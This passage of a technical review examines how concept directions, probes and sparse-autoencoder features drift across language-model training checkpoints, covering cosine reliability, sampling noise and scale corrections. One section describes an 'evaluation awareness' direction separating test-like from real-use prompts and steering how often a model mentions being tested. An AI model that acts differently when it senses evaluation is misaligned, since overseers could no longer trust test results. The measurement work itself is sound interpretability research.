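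The Apertus results also suggest that cosine similarity is an unreliable predictor of whether a vector will keep working. Apertus's vectors drifted less than OLMo's, but its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the post-trained model. Post-training may have changed how the model responds to the direction, which a comparison of pretraining checkpoints can't detect.

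### Directions that move after their meaning settles

Persona vectors depend on a researcher's choice of concept and prompts. Xu and colleagues avoided this choice with SAE-Track, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to learn a large dictionary of feature directions without labels. Their main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They compared each feature's decoder vector, the direction that the autoencoder adds when the feature is active, with its final decoder vector.

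The cosines were low or flat at first, then rose quickly, and finally levelled off at high values. Xu and colleagues also used the text that activated each feature most strongly to judge when its meaning had become stable. Many features' directions kept moving after their meaning had stabilised. The researchers found similar patterns in other layers, in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and in two sizes of GPT-2.

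How Xu and colleagues trained their autoencoders affects how much drift they could detect. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can learn different features, so feature 500 in one may not match feature 500 in the other. Starting each autoencoder from the previous one's weights keeps the numbering consistent. In their Pythia-410M example, they trained the first autoencoder on 300 million tokens and each later one on only 5 or 15 million.

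This can make directions look more stable than they are. If the best direction for a feature turns by 10 degrees between two checkpoints, but the short training run moves the decoder vector only halfway, the measured drift is 5 degrees. And if several directions would reconstruct the activations equally well, the training loss doesn't push the vector away from the one it started from, even though an autoencoder trained from scratch might have learned another.

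Starting from the previous weights can also have the opposite effect late in training. If the decoder vectors lag behind the model, they will keep moving for a while after the model has stopped changing. Some of the drift in features with a settled meaning could come from this lag. Researchers could measure it by training an autoencoder for a second round on the same checkpoint and seeing how far its directions move.

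Xu and colleagues tested a related worry that the early autoencoders might fill the dictionary with simple features and leave too little room for later ones. They started with the autoencoder for the final checkpoint and fine-tuned it on progressively earlier checkpoints. The overall pattern of formation and alignment was the same, which is good evidence that the order of training did not create it. But each autoencoder in the reversed series still started from its neighbour, so the same lag could be present in both directions. A series of short training runs also tends to move away from its starting point in either direction. The reversed run therefore gives no estimate of how much the shared weights inflate the cosines.

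The researchers also compared the last autoencoder in the series with one trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint. The two rebuilt the activations with similar accuracy and used a similar number of features at a time. The short training runs were therefore good enough for the autoencoder's task, but two autoencoders can be equally accurate and still have different directions.

### Slower drift late in training

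The PolyPythias runs provide a check on whether drift also slows down in other seeds and model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Most of the tasks have more than two classes, so they compared consecutive checkpoints by principal angles. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then fell to a final value of around 20 degrees. The trajectories were very similar across the five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.94.

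The initial rise in angle is hard to interpret because the gap between Pythia checkpoints doubles each time up to step 512. Probes that turned at a constant rate would also show a rise. The spacing can't explain the later fall, because the gaps don't get shorter after step 1,000.

The learning rate might explain the slowdown, however. Pythia's learning rate increases during a short warm-up and then declines for the rest of the run. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows this schedule, with a peak around step 2,000. Smaller updates move the weights less, so directions can drift more slowly even if the model hasn't finished learning the concept. Measuring drift against the sum of the learning rates between two checkpoints, instead of the number of steps, could separate the two explanations.

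For most tasks, the probes' performance had levelled off by about step 10,000, except in the smallest models. The probes kept turning after that, much as Xu and colleagues' features kept moving after their meanings had settled, but the two findings may have different causes. An angle of 20 degrees between consecutive checkpoints corresponds to a cosine of 0.94. If the probe turns in a new direction each time, the cosine falls to 0.54 over ten checkpoint intervals. If the angle comes only from random variation in fitting the probes, the cosine stays at 0.94. The published angles cover only consecutive checkpoints, so they are consistent with both possibilities.

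### Base models and their post-trained versions

The highest cosines in this literature come from post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compares the direction that separates prompts suggesting a test from prompts suggesting ordinary use across four stages of OLMo-3: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training (DPO) and the final reasoning model. The cosine between the base and post-trained directions was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 (an angle of 34 degrees) in the 32B model. Among the three post-trained stages, it was at least 0.998 in both models.

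These directions are mean differences over 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other refers to an AI evaluator. With so few pairs, the direction probably reflects quirks of the particular sentences as well as the concept. The researchers used the same pairs at every stage, so those quirks stay largely the same and can raise the cosine. A value of 0.998 shows that the post-trained models process these 32 prompts in almost the same way, but not that 16 other pairs would give the same direction.

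The gap between the base model and the later checkpoints is harder to explain by sampling error, because this comparison also uses the same prompts for every checkpoint. The gap agrees with another finding in the paper, that the direction became better at separating benchmark questions from real conversations after SFT and changed little afterwards. However, the researchers applied a chat format and took the activation at the last token. If the format differed between the base model and the later checkpoints, that would also lower the cosine.

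Steering the 7B model with the vector had a progressively stronger effect on how often the model mentioned being tested, even across the post-trained stages whose directions were almost identical. Later layers can change how they use a direction that stays in place, and raw cosine similarity does not measure that change.

### Rotation, noise and shared components

Raw cosine understates stability when the whole activation space rotates. Researchers can partially check for this without alignment by measuring the angles between concepts at checkpoints s and t, since a rotation preserves those angles. If sentiment and formality are 45 degrees apart at both checkpoints, and each has turned by 30 degrees from its earlier position, a common rotation is a plausible explanation. If the angle between them has changed, a rotation can't fully explain the drift.

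In the persona study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the vectors for all four traits at every checkpoint. The sycophancy vector stayed near its starting point while the others moved, which suggests that the vectors did not simply rotate together. This evidence is weak because a flat map distorts distances between vectors with thousands of coordinates, and because some shared rotations would leave one direction unchanged.

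Noise in the estimates also lowers the cosine, even when the true direction has not moved. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, an apparent drift of 36 degrees.

Raw cosine overstates stability when both directions contain a large component that has little to do with the concept. Outlier dimensions can produce such a component, and so can a difference in length or format between the two sets of prompts.

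Whole activations are even more prone to this problem. Xu and colleagues found that, early in one GPT-2 run, the activations for unrelated texts had pairwise cosines close to 1. A mean difference removes a shared component only if it is equally strong in both classes.

Comparing different concepts across checkpoints can reveal a shared component. If the evil direction at checkpoint s has a cosine of 0.9 with the evil direction at checkpoint t, but also 0.9 with the humorous direction at checkpoint t, most of the apparent stability is not specific to evil. This comparison is harder to interpret when the traits are related. On Moskvoretskii and colleagues' map, the evil and impolite vectors moved along parallel paths, which could be an artefact of the prompts or reflect a real connection between the traits, such as hostility.

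## Sampling noise and the choice of direction estimator

Before we can attribute an angle between two concept directions to training, we need to know how large an angle sampling error alone would produce. The choice of estimator also matters, because a probe direction can change between two checkpoints when the mean-difference direction does not.

### The error in a mean difference

Suppose a researcher has n examples with the concept and n without it. Let v be the true mean difference, which an unlimited supply of examples would give. The within-class covariance Σ is a d × d matrix that describes how activations scatter around their class mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The sum of the diagonal, the trace tr(Σ), is the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean.

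The average of n independent examples has 1/n of the variance of a single example, so the expected squared error of each class mean is tr(Σ)/n. The errors in the two means are independent, so their variances add up when we subtract one mean from the other:

E = 2 tr(Σ) / n

The estimate therefore has an average squared length of |v|² + E. Two independent estimates have only v in common, so their dot product is |v|² on average. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the approximate cosine between them, which is the reliability:

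r = |v|² / (|v|² + E)

For example, suppose a model has a width of 4,096, a variance of 1 in every coordinate and a true mean difference of length 10. With 100 examples per class, E is 82 and r is 100/182, or 0.55. Two researchers who separately collected 100 examples per class would get directions about 57 degrees apart from the same model. They would each need about 1,560 examples per class to reach a reliability of 0.95.

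High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. In the example, the class means are 10 standard deviations apart along the true direction and about 7 apart along a typical estimate, so either researcher's direction would classify new examples almost perfectly.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the same result for noise with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If we split n examples per class into two halves, the expected cosine between the two estimates is 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = n|v|²/(σ²d). The 4 replaces the 2 in our formula because each half has only n/2 examples. In simulations, the formula was accurate to 0.0015 as κ varied over three orders of magnitude. The paper argues that studies of compressed models usually have the formula but lack the ratio |v|/σ, which is needed to judge whether a published cosine is high or low.

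Pairing each positive example with a negative one of the same topic and length can reduce the error without more examples. Much of the scatter then cancels in the subtraction, and E becomes the trace of the covariance of the pair differences, divided by n.

### Correcting a cosine for noise

Now compare two checkpoints, using different examples for each so that the errors are independent. The dot product of the two estimates is still v_s · v_t on average, but the errors make both vectors longer. Noise therefore shrinks the cosine, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

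measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_s r_t)

If the true cosine is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the measured cosine is about 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.62. A true angle of 26 degrees is therefore measured as about 51 degrees.

Dividing the measured cosine by √(r_s r_t) reverses the effect, but the result is sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. If a researcher estimated r_s as 0.5 instead of 0.6, the corrected cosine would be 0.99, and the direction would seem to have hardly moved. When the reliabilities are very low, the corrected cosine can exceed 1.

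Attenuation can also create a false trend. A concept direction is often short early in training, before the model separates the two classes well, so its reliability is low. If r is 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 0.9 at the final one, a direction that never moved would have a measured cosine of 0.42 between the two checkpoints. The cosine with the final checkpoint would then rise as reliability improved. This could partly explain the rising curves for persona vectors.

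### Estimating reliability from split halves

We can't calculate r by simply inserting the estimated direction into the formula, because its length already includes the error and r would come out too high. The usual solution is to split the examples:

1. Divide the examples in each class at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Compute a direction from each half and take the cosine between the two, r_half.
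3. Convert this to the reliability of the full set with the Spearman–Brown formula, r = 2r_half / (1 + r_half).
4. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

The third step is needed because halving the number of examples doubles the error from E to 2E, so r_half = |v|² / (|v|² + 2E). Substituting this into the Spearman–Brown formula gives the original expression for r. A split-half cosine of 0.60 implies a full-set reliability of 0.75.

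*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used this method to check its finding that the effects of irrelevant prompt text on individual questions were almost uncorrelated between the eight models it tested. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, split-half correlations were at least 0.60, so the reliability was at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as 0.22 or more, so noise alone could not explain values near zero. The same argument can support a claim of large drift. If both checkpoints have a reliability of 0.75, an unchanged direction should have a measured cosine of about 0.75, and a value of 0.2 is much too low to be explained by noise alone.

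Related examples have to stay in the same half of the split. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compared the direction for the cost of a missed case with the one for the cost of a false alarm. It divided the data by patient and judged the cosine between the two directions against a split-half ceiling instead of against 1. Similarly, if 200 prompts come from ten templates, all the prompts from one template should go in the same half. Otherwise, both halves contain the quirks of the same templates, and the estimated reliability is too high.

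### Using the same examples at both checkpoints

Researchers usually run the same examples through both checkpoints, which makes the errors correlated. Suppose the positive reviews in a sample happen to discuss horror films more often than the negative ones do. The estimated sentiment direction then has a horror component at both checkpoints, and this component raises the cosine between them. If c is the cosine between the two errors, then:

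measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_s r_t) + c × √((1 − r_s)(1 − r_t))

Suppose both reliabilities are 0.5, the true cosine is 0.6 and c is 0.9. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is 0.45, so the measured cosine is 0.75 and the direction looks more stable than it is. Correcting for attenuation would make the overestimate worse, since it divides 0.75 by 0.5 and gives 1.5. If the two checkpoints are identical, the measured cosine is exactly 1, however unreliable the direction is.

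Disjoint examples solve this problem. The researcher computes directions from halves A and B at both checkpoints, and then compares half A at one checkpoint with half B at the other:

corrected cosine = cos(v_s from A, v_t from B) / √(cos(v_s from A, v_s from B) × cos(v_t from A, v_t from B))

The formula needs no Spearman–Brown correction because every direction in it comes from half the examples. The researcher can swap A and B and average over many splits. Splitting makes the estimate noisier because each direction uses only half the data. Using disjoint halves also doesn't remove a bias in the whole collection, such as positive examples that are consistently longer than negative ones.

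Sharing only some of the examples can also inflate a cosine. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B for six unrelated concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six used one set of 40 neutral statements. The paper attributes the increase to a general difference between neutral text and everything else, but arithmetic could also contribute. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the cosine between a − c and b − c is about 0.5.

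### How high a cosine chance can produce

Reliability gives the cosine to expect if a direction has not moved. We also need a null baseline, which is the cosine to expect if two directions are unrelated. The simplest baseline uses isotropic random vectors, which are equally likely to point in any direction. In d dimensions, their cosines have a spread of 1/√d, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) confirms in simulations that the spread shrinks at this rate as the dimension grows.

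But this baseline is too easy to beat. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even meaningless mean differences tend to lie along the same few axes. To see this, a researcher can shuffle the labels at random and compute the mean difference between the two arbitrary groups. The result is pure noise, with a covariance proportional to that of the activations, which is close to Σ if the concept accounts for little of the total variance. For two independent vectors of this kind:

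- the dot product has a mean of zero and a standard deviation proportional to √tr(Σ²)
- the squared length of each vector is proportional to tr(Σ) on average

Dividing the first by the second gives a spread of about 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions:

PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

If all coordinates are independent with equal variance, PR equals d. If ten of the 4,096 coordinates instead have ten times the standard deviation of the rest, PR falls to about 250 and the spread rises to 0.063. A cosine of 0.15 is then only 2.4 standard deviations from zero, compared with 9.6 under the isotropic baseline. If Σ differs between the checkpoints, the spread becomes √(tr(Σ_s Σ_t) / (tr Σ_s × tr Σ_t)). When PR is very small, the approximation is poor, and using the distribution of the shuffled cosines directly is better.

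Shuffling the labels independently at each checkpoint shows how similar unrelated directions are by chance. Using the same examples and the same shuffled labels at both checkpoints instead shows how stable an arbitrary direction is, which gives an estimate of c. If the sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.7 across two checkpoints and the identically shuffled directions also average 0.7, sentiment has been no more stable than an arbitrary contrast between the same texts.

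### Why a probe can turn when the mean difference does not

Unlike a mean difference, a probe direction depends on the scatter around the class means. The classic example is Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the classes as widely as possible relative to their scatter:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ v

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. Suppose v is (1, 1) at both checkpoints, and both coordinates have a variance of 1 at checkpoint s, so the discriminant there is also (1, 1). If the variance of the first coordinate rises to 4 by checkpoint t, the discriminant becomes (1/4, 1). It has turned by 31 degrees, although neither class mean has moved.

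Whether this rotation counts as drift depends on how researchers use the direction. It matters for a monitor, because the best way to detect the concept has changed, but it is misleading for someone asking whether the model has moved its positive examples relative to its negative ones.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two estimators with a continuous family of directions:

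w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps Σ and gives the mean difference. As λ falls to zero, the direction approaches the discriminant, provided that Σ has an inverse. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has none. The direction then approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations, which is a different object from Fisher's discriminant.

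They tested the family on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best near λ = τ, the average variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ at 10 to 316 times τ. The cosine between the mean difference and the probe end of the family was between 0.25 and 0.46, so the two can be more than 60 degrees apart within a single model.

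Computing the cosine at several values of λ would help to show whether drift comes from the means or the scatter. In the example above, the turn of 31 degrees shrinks to 17 degrees at λ = τ, 3 degrees at 10τ and zero for the mean difference. If a direction is unstable only at small λ, changes in the scatter have probably affected it.

### Regularisation and random seeds

Logistic regression has the same ideal direction as the discriminant if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. But researchers often have fewer examples than dimensions, and countless weight vectors then separate the training examples perfectly. A penalty on large weights (regularisation) selects one of them. Sadeghi and Becker note that, with almost no penalty, the probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. That direction depends mainly on the few examples nearest the boundary,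 and these may change between checkpoints.

The effect of the penalty λ depends on its size relative to τ, which was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. The same λ would therefore give nearly the mean difference in Llama and nearly the discriminant in Gemma. Checkpoints of one run differ less than this, but if the scatter grows during training, a fixed λ still moves the estimate towards the discriminant. Keeping λ/τ constant prevents this shift.

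Changes in the random seed also move the measured directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six categories of moral content, such as care and loyalty, on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. At first, he did not fix the seed and resumed the run in batches. The average cosine between the six directions jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. Fixing the seed removed these jumps and left the probe accuracy curve unchanged.

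Each of these probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences. The data therefore left most of the weight vector undetermined, and the vector could retain much of its random starting point. Fixing the seed makes the results repeatable, but it can overstate stability because probes at different checkpoints then share the same random component. Starting all the weights at zero would avoid this, as would training a penalised logistic regression to convergence, since it has only one solution. Another option is to average over seeds, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does with three seeds for a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

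### What a bootstrap score means

Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether his directions were stable under resampling. For each moral category, he had 32 training pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral twin. His bootstrap had three steps:

1. Draw 32 pairs at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Retrain the probe and take the cosine between the new direction and the one from the full data.
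3. Repeat this 200 times and call the direction stable if the average cosine is above 0.8.

In the 1B model, all but one of the directions from layer 6 onwards passed, and the exception was at 0.792. Most directions in the first six layers had averages between 0.74 and 0.80. In the 7B model, 110 of the 192 combinations of category and layer passed, and the rest fell between 0.72 and 0.80.

These scores are less reassuring than they look, because each new sample is drawn from the pairs in the original one. The bootstrap direction contains the error in the full-data direction, plus a second error of about the same size. For a mean difference, the expected cosine is about 1/√(2 − r), where r is the direction's reliability. A direction that is pure noise, with r equal to zero, would still score 0.71, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a reliability of only 0.44. The study used probes, so the conversion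 is approximate, but running the same bootstrap with shuffled labels would show what score to expect from noise. This check matters even more for the study's 15 moral-dilemma directions, which had only 16 training pairs each and a passing threshold of 0.7. Of the 240 combinations, 239 passed.

Low reliability would also affect the study's main results. The average cosine between the moral directions rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as the model forming a shared moral component. Probe accuracy rose from chance to 97% over the same period, so reliability probably rose too, which could explain part of the increase in cosine. It can't explain all of it, because the fully trained model's moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, far above the 0.013 he found for unrelated concepts using the same estimation method.

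In the same study, the cosine between a category's probe direction and its mean-difference direction within one checkpoint was 0.67 to 0.72, an angle of about 46 degrees. Anyone who used a probe at one checkpoint and a mean difference at the next would therefore find a large "drift" even if the model hadn't changed. A third method, which takes the first principal component of the pair differences, gave directions with even lower cosines to the probe directions, 0.07 to 0.26.

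### Drift measured with both estimators

Using both estimators at both checkpoints can rule out some explanations for a low cosine. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compares the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. It uses 200 reasoning prompts and 200 factual-recall prompts of similar length, and takes the activation at the last prompt token in all 28 layers.

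The cosine between the base and GRPO directions averaged 0.453 for the mean difference and 0.445 for the probe. Both were lowest near layer 15, at about 0.17. New probes still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly after GRPO, with an AUC of 1.00. Within one checkpoint, the cosine between the two estimators' directions averaged 0.85.

A change in scatter alone can't explain these results, because it would have left the mean difference unchanged. Sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation. If the noise were equal in every direction, the 99.75% accuracy of the mean difference at layer 18 would imply a reliability of about 0.8. This is only a rough guide, because real noise is uneven. But Nabi also used the same 400 prompts at both checkpoints, which tends to raise the cosine.

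The direction may partly represent mathematical vocabulary, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with 96% accuracy. GRPO training used mathematics problems, so it may have changed how the model handles this vocabulary more than how it handles reasoning in general.

It is also unclear whether this direction moved more than others did. Nabi found that whole activations changed too, with the cosine between a prompt's activations before and after GRPO falling from 0.99 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last. He considers this consistent with the change in direction, but the match is only partial, since the concept directions turned most in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. He acknowledges that separating the two effects would require a null distribution of directions unrelated to the task, which he did not construct.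 He could build one from the activations he saved by shuffling the labels, using the same shuffle at both checkpoints, and computing the mean differences. If the resulting directions also had cosines of about 0.45 between checkpoints, the reasoning direction would have moved no more than an arbitrary one.

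## Correcting for changes in activation norm and scale

Activations change in both size and direction during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the average length, or norm, of OLMo-3-7B's residual-stream vectors varied widely between checkpoints, especially early in pretraining. Some changes in size don't affect the cosine between two concept directions, but others can make a direction look far more or less stable than it is. Researchers can correct for these changes in several ways, though most corrections also remove something that might count as drift.

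### Three changes in scale

Suppose an activation is x at checkpoint s. By checkpoint t, it could have changed in three simple ways:

- Uniform growth turns x into ax, where a is the same positive number for every input and coordinate.
- A shift of the mean turns x into x + c, where c is the same vector for every input.
- Uneven growth turns x into Dx, where D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor.

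Scaling all activations by the same positive factor changes the length of the mean-difference vector v but not its direction, and adding the same vector to every activation leaves v unchanged. If each coordinate is scaled by a different factor, v becomes Dv, where D is the diagonal matrix of those factors, and Dv usually points in a different direction from v.

But a shift does change the cosine between whole activations. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.96.

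For a probe frozen at checkpoint s, uniform growth in the activations multiplies w · x but not the offset b, and shifting the activations by a constant vector c adds w · c to every score. Neither changes the ranking of the inputs, so the AUC stays the same. But a threshold that worked at checkpoint s may now flag almost every input or almost none.

| Quantity | Uniform growth | Shift of the mean | Uneven growth |
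|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between mean-difference directions | No effect | No effect | Usually changes |
| Length of the mean difference | Changes | No effect | Usually changes |
| Cosine between whole activations | No effect | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| AUC of a frozen probe | No effect | No effect | Usually changes |
| Inputs above a frozen probe's threshold | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |

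### Uneven growth in real training runs

In real runs, activations grow unevenly over time and across layers. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked the largest absolute values in the residual streams of Pythia models. These values rose rapidly at the start of training, peaked and then slowly declined. The first few layers never developed such large values, and the last layer had few by the end. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) found a similar early peak and decline in the ratio of the largest value to the median, although the curves differed between shallow, middle and deep layers.

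The extreme values occur mainly at one token, usually the first, which attention heads attend to when no other token is useful. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tracks this token's activation through training. In Pythia-410M, three coordinates accounted for 55% of the activation's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end. These three had been the largest since about step 4,000, but runs with other seeds had different ones. The paper also shows that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, causes the later fall in overall scale. When a small model was trained further without weight decay, its median activation size kept rising.

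The choice of token therefore affects how much these outliers matter. Their values hardly vary between inputs, so they should cancel in a mean difference, but averaging over whole texts can prevent this if the texts differ in length. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and all other tokens have a value of 0. If the positive texts are 20 tokens long and the negative texts are 25, their averages in that coordinate are 50 and 40, and the difference of 10 reflects only length. Leaving out the first token removes this difference. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that pooling these early tokens with later ones also greatly inflates the variation in norm.

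Growth is uneven across the other axes too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied the covariance of last-token activations in OLMo and Pythia. The activations first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out as their effective number of dimensions grew two- to threefold, and finally concentrated along the dominant axes again. The effect of a scale correction can therefore depend on which checkpoints from a run are compared.

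### Two misleading cosines

Suppose a concept direction is (1, 0, 3) at checkpoint s and (0, 1, 3) at checkpoint t. The dot product is 9 and both vectors have length √10, so the cosine is 0.9. Without the third coordinate, the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. If the third coordinate reflects something unrelated to the concept, such as punctuation, raw cosine greatly overstates the concept's stability.

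Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an extreme version of this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the cosines between words' activations. In one XLNet layer, one coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet, so a large share of the cosine can come from coordinates that matter little to the model's output. However, they compared whole activations within one model, not mean differences.

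A quick check is to replace the entries of each direction with their ranks and correlate the ranks. In the example, the ranks are (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), and their correlation is only 0.5. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compared cosine and rank measures on 19 text encoders and traced the gap between them to a few oversized dimensions.

Uneven growth can also lower the cosine. Suppose the direction is (1, 0.1) at checkpoint s and (1, 3) at checkpoint t. The cosine between them is 0.41, an angle of 66 degrees. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the activations stays at 1 along the first axis but grows from 0.1 to 3 along the second. The classes are then one standard deviation apart along each axis at both checkpoints. Dividing the second coordinate at checkpoint t by 30, the factor by which the standard deviation grew, gives (1, 0.1) again.

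Raw cosine understates stability here if we treat the growth as a change of units, but not if we want to reuse the old vector for steering, because that vector now points 66 degrees away from the new mean difference. A probe direction would also turn, but towards the first axis instead of the second, because a probe gives less weight to an axis as its spread grows.

### Centring and unit length

Centring subtracts each checkpoint's mean activation from all its activations. This removes the effect of a shift on cosines between activations, but it can't change a mean difference, because the subtracted mean cancels out. It also doesn't reduce the variance of an outlier coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by comparing cosines between words with human ratings of their similarity. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the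 outlier coordinates varied enormously from word to word.

"Scaling to unit length" can refer to scaling the finished direction or scaling every activation before taking the means. Scaling the finished direction has no effect on the cosine. Scaling the activations gives a different direction, because inputs with large norms then have less influence on the means.

Scaling activations to unit length seems to lose little information about concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* reports that probes trained on unit-length activations were almost as accurate as ordinary probes, while probes that used only the norm were close to chance. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the directions stay the same, and unit scaling can create drift. Suppose the positive activation is (1, 0) and the negative one is (0, 1), so v is (1, −1). A shift of (3, 0) moves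 them to (4, 0) and (3, 1) without changing v. If we scale each activation to unit length before taking the mean difference, the same shift turns it by 36 degrees.

### Standardising coordinates and removing components

Standardisation centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation. In the second example, it turns both directions into (1, 1), with a cosine of 1. It was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, where it brought cosines closer to human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT.

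Whether standardisation helps in the first example depends on why the third coordinate is large. If its standard deviation is 30 and the others' are 1, the directions become (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), with a cosine of about 0.01. But if all three coordinates have the same standard deviation, they are scaled equally and the cosine stays at 0.9. A consistent difference between the two sets of prompts can therefore remain after standardisation. Standardisation can also magnify coordinates that hardly vary, and it can't undo a stretch along a diagonal, because it rescales each coordinate separately.

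Another approach is to remove the first few principal components, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. These needn't line up with single coordinates, so removing them can deal with a diagonal stretch. It is hard to decide how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven and still found poor agreement with human ratings in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number significantly helped GPT-2.

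The removed components can also differ between checkpoints, because two components with almost equal variance can easily swap order. Removing the same subspace from both checkpoints avoids this. Removal can also discard part of the concept direction itself. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, directions for word-level concepts tended to avoid the axes of highest variance, so removal is less risky on average, but a researcher still needs to measure how much of a particular direction is lost.

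### Whitening

Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction:

z = C^(−1/2) (x − m)

where m is the mean activation and C is the covariance matrix. The result has a mean of zero, a variance of 1 along every axis and no correlation between coordinates. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) shows this on real activations, whose coordinates had different means and variances and were substantially correlated beforehand.

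Whitening corrects for diagonal stretches and keeps every component, but it amplifies the axes where activations vary least. If the concept lies elsewhere, this adds mostly noise. Suppose ten axes have a standard deviation of 30, the other 4,086 have a standard deviation of 1, and we have 100 examples per class. A mean difference of length 90 along one of the ten large axes has a reliability of 0.97. Whitening shrinks the difference to a length of 3 and makes each small axis contribute as much noise as each large one, so the reliability falls to 0.10.

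Whitening has the opposite effect on a mean difference of length 10 along one of the small axes. It raises the reliability from 0.28, which is low because of noise from the ten large axes, to 0.55. If concepts tend to lie along low-variance axes, as *Concepts Whisper* suggests, whitening could make their directions easier to measure.

These figures assume that we know C exactly. In practice, researchers estimate it, and the smallest estimated variances tend to be too low. If the true variance along an axis is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0025, whitening multiplies that axis by 20 instead of 10. With fewer examples than dimensions, some estimated variances are zero and the formula fails. Adding a small constant to every variance limits both problems, but the whitening is then only partial.

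Whitening also complicates comparisons between checkpoints because it doesn't fix the coordinate system: whitened activations stay white under any rotation. One version uses the principal components as its new axes, in order of variance, so if two components swap places, the whitened directions can appear to turn. The formula above avoids this relabelling, but whitening each checkpoint separately can still leave a rotation between them.

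### Measuring after the model's own normalisation

A transformer's layers receive the residual stream only after normalisation, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square (RMS) and applies the learned gains. Computing concept directions after this step puts them in the units the next layer uses. In the second example, if the gain on the second axis had fallen by a factor of 30, the next layer would receive the same direction at both checkpoints, apart from any effect of dividing each token's vector by its own RMS.

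In practice, the gains seem to offset only a small part of the growth. In McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the gain on the largest coordinate fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, compared with a typical gain of about 1.25 at that layer. The largest value in one layer of the same model reached about 400 times the median. Normalisation also divides every coordinate by the RMS, which outliers raise, so a larger outlier makes the other coordinates smaller.

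The gains also change during training. Conjecture found that they typically fell in Pythia's first block and rose in later ones. A direction can therefore drift after normalisation while staying constant in the residual stream, or the reverse. Because each layer has its own gains, a direction may also look different at the input to one layer than at the input to another. Comparing the cosines before and after normalisation would show how much the gains contribute to the measured drift.

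### Steering strength and noise tolerance

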